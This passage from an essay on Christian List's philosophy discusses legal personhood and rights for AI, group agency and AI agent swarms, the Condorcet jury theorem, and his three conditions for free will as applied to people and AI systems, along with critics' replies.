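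List thinks AI systems could have derivative rights, and legal personhood along with them, if this served the interests of people and perhaps animals. In 2021 he suspected that it would not while AI systems had only limited autonomy. A 2017 European Parliament report had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" who must make good any damage they cause. Critics thought manufacturers wanted this to avoid responsibility themselves. List replied that directors and managers remain responsible for their own conduct even though the law treats their company as a person, and that the same would be true of the people behind a robot.

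If non-derivative rights depended on how well something can reason and act, a sufficiently capable company would deserve the same rights as a human being. List avoids this conclusion by holding that only entities that are conscious, or at least potentially conscious, can have such rights. An entity is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that entity. He does not require consciousness for responsibility, so an AI system could in principle be responsible for a harm without mattering for its own sake.

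In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List had already argued that groups are not conscious. He drew on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness requires a system whose parts exchange information in a highly integrated way. The mammalian cortex has this kind of integration, but a company does not. In 2021 he extended the argument to conventional computers. He added that computers built more like brains might have the necessary structure, and that we would then have to consider whether they had rights of their own. The argument depends on a disputed theory of consciousness, although List thinks some rival theories might lead to similar conclusions.

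### Swarms of AI agents

Most of the AI systems that List discussed in 2021 do one kind of job, such as driving, diagnosing illness or trading shares. He wrote that human-level AI did not yet exist, and he imagined training a car's moral judgment on thousands of traffic situations, each paired with the right response. Within a few years researchers were putting moral dilemmas to general-purpose language models. Dai cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 scored in the range of a graduate student on a test of moral development. A driverless car of 2021 could not have done this, but a good score doesn't show that a model would act on its answers, which moral agency also requires.

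AI agents now also work together in "swarms", which have solved mathematical problems and carried out illegal hacks. *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), published in October 2026, records a conversation about these swarms between List and Matija Franklin, who researches the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind. Franklin mentioned that Argentina's government was considering a legal status for corporations run by AI, which would combine List's two kinds of artificial agent in one legal person.

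List told Franklin that group agents were arguably the first artificial agents, and named the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest that survive. He again excluded crowds, even those that show patterns no individual intended. By this standard, thousands of AI agents working on unrelated tasks would resemble a crowd, while a few that shared their findings and divided up the work towards a common goal would be more like a firm. The theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 would apply to such a group too, since it doesn't depend on the voters being human. If the agents settled every question by majority vote, the group could contradict itself.

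He also asked how we could punish an AI system. A court can take a corporation's assets, but an AI system may not have any. In 2021 he proposed backing the system with money or insurance to compensate victims. This would deter the system itself only if losing the money interfered with its goals.

When Franklin asked whether swarms already showed signs of group agency, List called the developments scary for society but fascinating to study, and brought up the benefits of combining many opinions. In the 1990s Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, used answers from multiple-choice exams to create an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer in the class. This "plurality student" did much better than the average real student.

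List explained the result with Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose three people vote on a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With five voters the figure is about 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, majority voting lowers accuracy, to 35.2% with three voters.

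In 2001, List and the political theorist Robert Goodin extended the Condorcet jury theorem to choices among more than two options, where the right option can get the most votes without a majority. For example, if 40% of students tend to choose the right answer on a multiple-choice exam and 20% choose each of three wrong answers, the right answer will almost certainly be the most common one in a large class.

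Whatever List's own view, the theorem offers less reassurance about a swarm of copies of one AI model. The copies share the same training, so they are likely to make many of the same mistakes. If three copies always give the same answer and are right 60% of the time, their majority is also right 60% of the time. If something in the training misleads every copy on 30% of questions, the majority can be right on at most 70% of them, however many copies vote. List and Dietrich found a similar limit for human juries in their 2004 paper. When all the jurors have the same evidence, adding more jurors cannot correct for misleading evidence.

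## From human free will to free will in AI

One of List's conditions for holding an AI system responsible is that it has enough control to choose between its options. A computer may never have options, since it only follows its program. People may not either, if the laws of physics determine everything they do. List had been working on the human case since 2009, and in 2025 he applied his answer to AI.

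### Mental causes

Some sceptics about free will argue that our brains make us act and our intentions make no difference. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim made this idea precise in his exclusion argument. When you raise your arm, the state of your neurons is enough to make it rise. Your intention depends on that state but is not identical to it, because a different pattern of firing could have produced the same intention. Kim argued that if the neurons are enough, the intention has nothing left to cause.

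List and the philosopher Peter Menzies replied in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* (2009). They borrowed an example from Stephen Yablo, in which a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target. The crimson colour is enough to make it peck, but it would have pecked at scarlet too, so the target's redness makes the difference.

For List and Menzies, a state is a difference-making cause of an effect if two things are true in all relevantly similar circumstances:

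- If the state were present, the effect would occur.
- If the state were absent, the effect would not occur.

Being crimson fails the second test, while being red passes both. List and Menzies thought the same could be true of neurons and intentions. At Caltech, Richard Andersen's group recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and predicted with 67.5% accuracy which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. They used average firing rates, and many different sequences of firing give the same average. With a different sequence, the monkey could still have had the same intention and reached for the same piece of fruit. The exact sequence therefore fails the second test, but the intention can pass both.

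List and Menzies concluded that no general principle rules out mental causes. The difference-maker can be a mental state or a physical one, depending on the system, so it also makes sense to ask which it is in a computer.

### Doing otherwise in a deterministic world

Determinism is the view that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. If it is true, it seems that nobody could ever have acted differently. Some philosophers reply that "she could have done otherwise" only means that she would have succeeded if she had tried. List thinks this definition is too weak, because it would count somebody as able to do otherwise even if an obsession made them unable to try anything else.

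List wanted to show that other actions are really possible, even in a deterministic world. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, which he finished in 2012 and published in 2014, he argued that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. A simple illustration, smaller than List's own diagrams, shows how this works. Suppose a system can start in one of two micro-states, a and b. Its laws always take it from a to c and from b to d. Now suppose that a and b are the same state at the coarser level of psychology, while c and d are different actions:

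| | Micro-level | Macro-level |
|---|---|---|
| One possible history | a, then c | deciding what to drink, then taking tea |
| Another possible history | b, then d | deciding what to drink, then taking coffee |

List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree from then on. By this definition, the same system can correctly be described as deterministic at the micro-level and indeterministic at the macro-level, because two histories that differ from the start at the micro-level can begin in the same macro-level state and then diverge.

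List thinks that when we ask what a person can do, we are asking about the macro-level. If we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean that this was open to him given his capacities as an agent, not given the position of every particle in Rome.

Many people object that the system was in a or b all along, so only one drink was ever possible and we just didn't know which. In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List replies that this merely repeats that the system is deterministic at the micro-level, which he accepts. He adds that there may be no lowest level that settles whether the world is deterministic. He and Marcus Pivato have described a hypothetical world with endless levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic. It would make no sense to ask whether that world was deterministic as such.

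List agrees that alternatives alone are not enough for free will. A coin toss also has two possible outcomes if we describe it coarsely enough, and nobody thinks the coin is free. The coin has no goals and doesn't select heads for a reason, so its outcomes are random rather than options like those an agent has.

### *Why Free Will Is Real* and its critics

List's 2019 book, for which he won the Gittler Award, brings these ideas together. He holds that a being has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

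- **Intentional agency:** it acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

List argues that people meet all three conditions, on the same grounds he gave for firms. Economists and psychologists, he says, cannot explain what people do without treating them as agents who choose between options. He admits that he would have to give up this conclusion if somebody found a successful deterministic theory of psychology.

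Graham (2020), in a review of *Why Free Will Is Real*, called the book "a gem" but complained that it omitted the best-known argument against its view, Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument. Van Inwagen argues that in a deterministic world, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix what you do, so you could do otherwise only if you could change one of them, which nobody can. List had answered this argument in a separate paper the same year. He thinks it illegitimately mixes two levels by drawing a conclusion about what an agent can do from premises about physics.

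Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, put the physical level and the agent's level into a single probabilistic model. Once he added determinism at the physical level, doing otherwise became impossible at the agent's level too. The dispute is therefore about whether we may reason about both levels at once. List does so when he says that a system's micro-state fixes its macro-state, so he needs a reason to allow that claim while ruling out his critics' arguments.

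In *Free Will* (2020), an exchange in the magazine *The Philosopher*, List debated the philosopher Gregg Caruso and the psychologist Cory Clark. Caruso accepts that people have goals and make choices of some kind, and that their intentions sometimes cause their actions. But he argues that nobody truly deserves praise or blame, because who we are and what we do ultimately result from factors beyond our control.

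Caruso also thinks alternatives at the level of the agent don't help. He imagines Farah, who has good reasons both to go to a meeting and to spend the day with a visiting friend. If nothing about her settles which she does, the outcome is luck, but if her character and reasons settle it, her psychology is deterministic and she isn't free by List's own standard.

List responds by distinguishing what an agent can do from what it is rational for the agent to do. Farah's reasons can favour going to the meeting without making it impossible for her to skip it, since people sometimes act against their own better judgment. This explains how a choice can be reasonable without being inevitable, but not why Farah deserves blame if she has the same reasons on two occasions and acts on them only once. Nor does it answer Caruso's point about character, though List thinks that point demands too much, since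 courts don't ask whether defendants controlled everything that shaped their personalities.

Clark objects that when social scientists explain why somebody chose tea, they look for causes such as genes, culture and price, and treat whatever is left over as noise. List pointed out in his 2014 paper that such causes usually account for only part of the variation in behaviour, but the rest could have causes that nobody has measured yet. His better evidence is that economists model people as choosing from a set of options, and that adding an option can change the economists' predictions even if nobody picks it.

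### Applying the conditions to AI

List touched on AI in two pages of the book. In *Free Will Is Real*, an interview about the book, he told the science writer John Horgan that chimpanzees arguably have a kind of free will and that future robots might too. He circulated a full paper, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), in December 2024, presented it at the ANU the following April, and published it in *Synthese*. He sets out criteria for free will in AI systems but does not declare that any current system has it.

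List's method is to ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view a system as meeting the three conditions. In his 2024 draft, he used a stricter test, requiring that this view of the system be indispensable. As in his 2021 paper, he treats a successful explanation as evidence, not proof.

The hardest question about intentional agency is whether language models have beliefs. A model may answer the same question differently when it is reworded, and critics have called such models "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns in text. List agrees with the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who think the question is largely empirical. A model trained to predict text may do so better if it has an accurate picture of the world.

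List also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models had learned representations of space and time. These representations stayed stable when the researchers reworded the prompt, and some individual artificial neurons encoded coordinates. This is evidence of something like beliefs about geography, but not of goals, which an intentional agent also needs.

List argues that when we explain a system as an agent, we already assume that it has alternatives. When investigators ask why a driverless car drove on instead of stopping at a junction, they treat stopping as something the car could have done. In his view, the car's deterministic program doesn't rule out alternatives, for the same reason that deterministic physics doesn't rule them out for people.

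The argument is harder to defend for software, because engineers can often save a program's complete state, run it again and get exactly the same result, which nobody can do with a person. List could reply that the engineers have repeated the micro-state, whereas his claim is about the macro-state. But anyone who doubted that reply about people will find it harder to accept about software, where the experiment is so easy to do.

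The two tests from 2009 apply to causal control. Suppose a trading program forecasts that a share's price will fall and sells the share. The forecast made the difference if the program would not have sold without it, and would still have sold if slightly different numbers inside the program had encoded the same forecast. If the sale depended on the exact numbers it actually used, we would have to explain the sale by the algorithm, and the program would lack control in List's sense.

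If a system passes, List attributes free will to the whole system, not to the computer it runs on. A phone doesn't acquire free will by running an app, just as a brain, considered as a physical organ, doesn't have free will even though the person does.

### Chess computers and thermostats

List denies that a chess computer or a thermostat has free will, although we can describe both as making choices. A chess computer considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best. We could also say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees, believes it is colder, and chooses to turn on the heating. But we can explain both perfectly well as mechanisms, and List attributes free will only where treating a system as an agent gives a clearly better explanation. An AI system may meet this condition if it is so complex that explaining it as a mechanism is not feasible in practice.

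This seems to make free will depend on our ignorance, because a language model would lose its free will once researchers learned to explain it entirely by its low-level workings. List can reply that explanations are only evidence, so the researchers would have discovered that the model never had free will. But he would have to say the same about people if neuroscientists ever explained human behavior entirely by the low-level workings of the brain.

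List does not think a free agent has to be unpredictable. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order. He still chooses the soft drink, and he could order wine instead.

List also does not require consciousness for free will. We can check his three conditions from the outside, while consciousness is a matter of first-person experience. He thinks a being could in principle make choices without experiencing anything, or have experiences without making choices. In another 2025 paper, he argued that organised groups can have free will, although he believes they are not conscious.

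List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since responsibility also requires moral competence. Great apes plausibly make choices and control what they do, but we don't hold them morally responsible because they largely lack the ability to make moral judgments. An AI system could therefore have free will and still not meet the conditions for responsibility that List set out in 2021.

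### Disagreements about free will in AI

The Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela uses List's conditions to reach a bolder conclusion. In *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), he argues that agents built from language models, with added memory and planning, already have "functional free will". According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, his two examples are Voyager, an existing agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional drone.

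Martela distinguishes functional free will from physical free will and does not claim that the agents are conscious. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but rejects the distinction, because it could suggest that functional free will is a lesser kind. List holds that there is only one kind of free will, which belongs to agents and not to physics.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, who commented on List's paper before publication, argued in 2018 that machines don't act on their own. He said we should speak of collaborations between humans and robots, because people start, supervise and manage what the machines do. List concedes that many AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them a prompt. He compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. In his view, a system can have free will while it is active, no matter who activated it. He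 also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for long periods and decides how to respond to threats that nobody foresaw.

List's description of AI systems as mostly waiting for prompts is out of date. By 2026, some agents worked for hours or days on a single instruction and chose the steps themselves. List posted the paper on arXiv in September 2026 with the text of August 2025, so it doesn't discuss these agents. They strengthen his reply to Nyholm, because he no longer has to imagine systems that make choices over long periods. They don't affect the three conditions, since List never required a system to set its own tasks. Nyholm could still say that a person gave the instruction and can stop the work, although the same is true of many employees.

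Two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran criticise List directly in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They think he conflates the ability to operate independently with the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. In their view, an agent has the second only if it can revise its ultimate goals in light of what it values. They believe this takes consciousness and emotions such as guilt, and that no current AI system can do it. They also fear that companies will escape blame by pointing to the free will of their products.

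List separates free will from responsibility, and in 2021 he insisted that the people behind an AI system must answer for their own part in any harm. A company might still try to use his theory to excuse itself, but it would be misusing the theory.

The two critics have a better point about ordinary language. They cite a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. List says his conditions capture the common-sense idea of free will. If most people think free will requires consciousness, his definition leaves out part of that idea. He can still defend it as a useful definition, because it lets us investigate whether a machine makes choices before we settle whether it is conscious.
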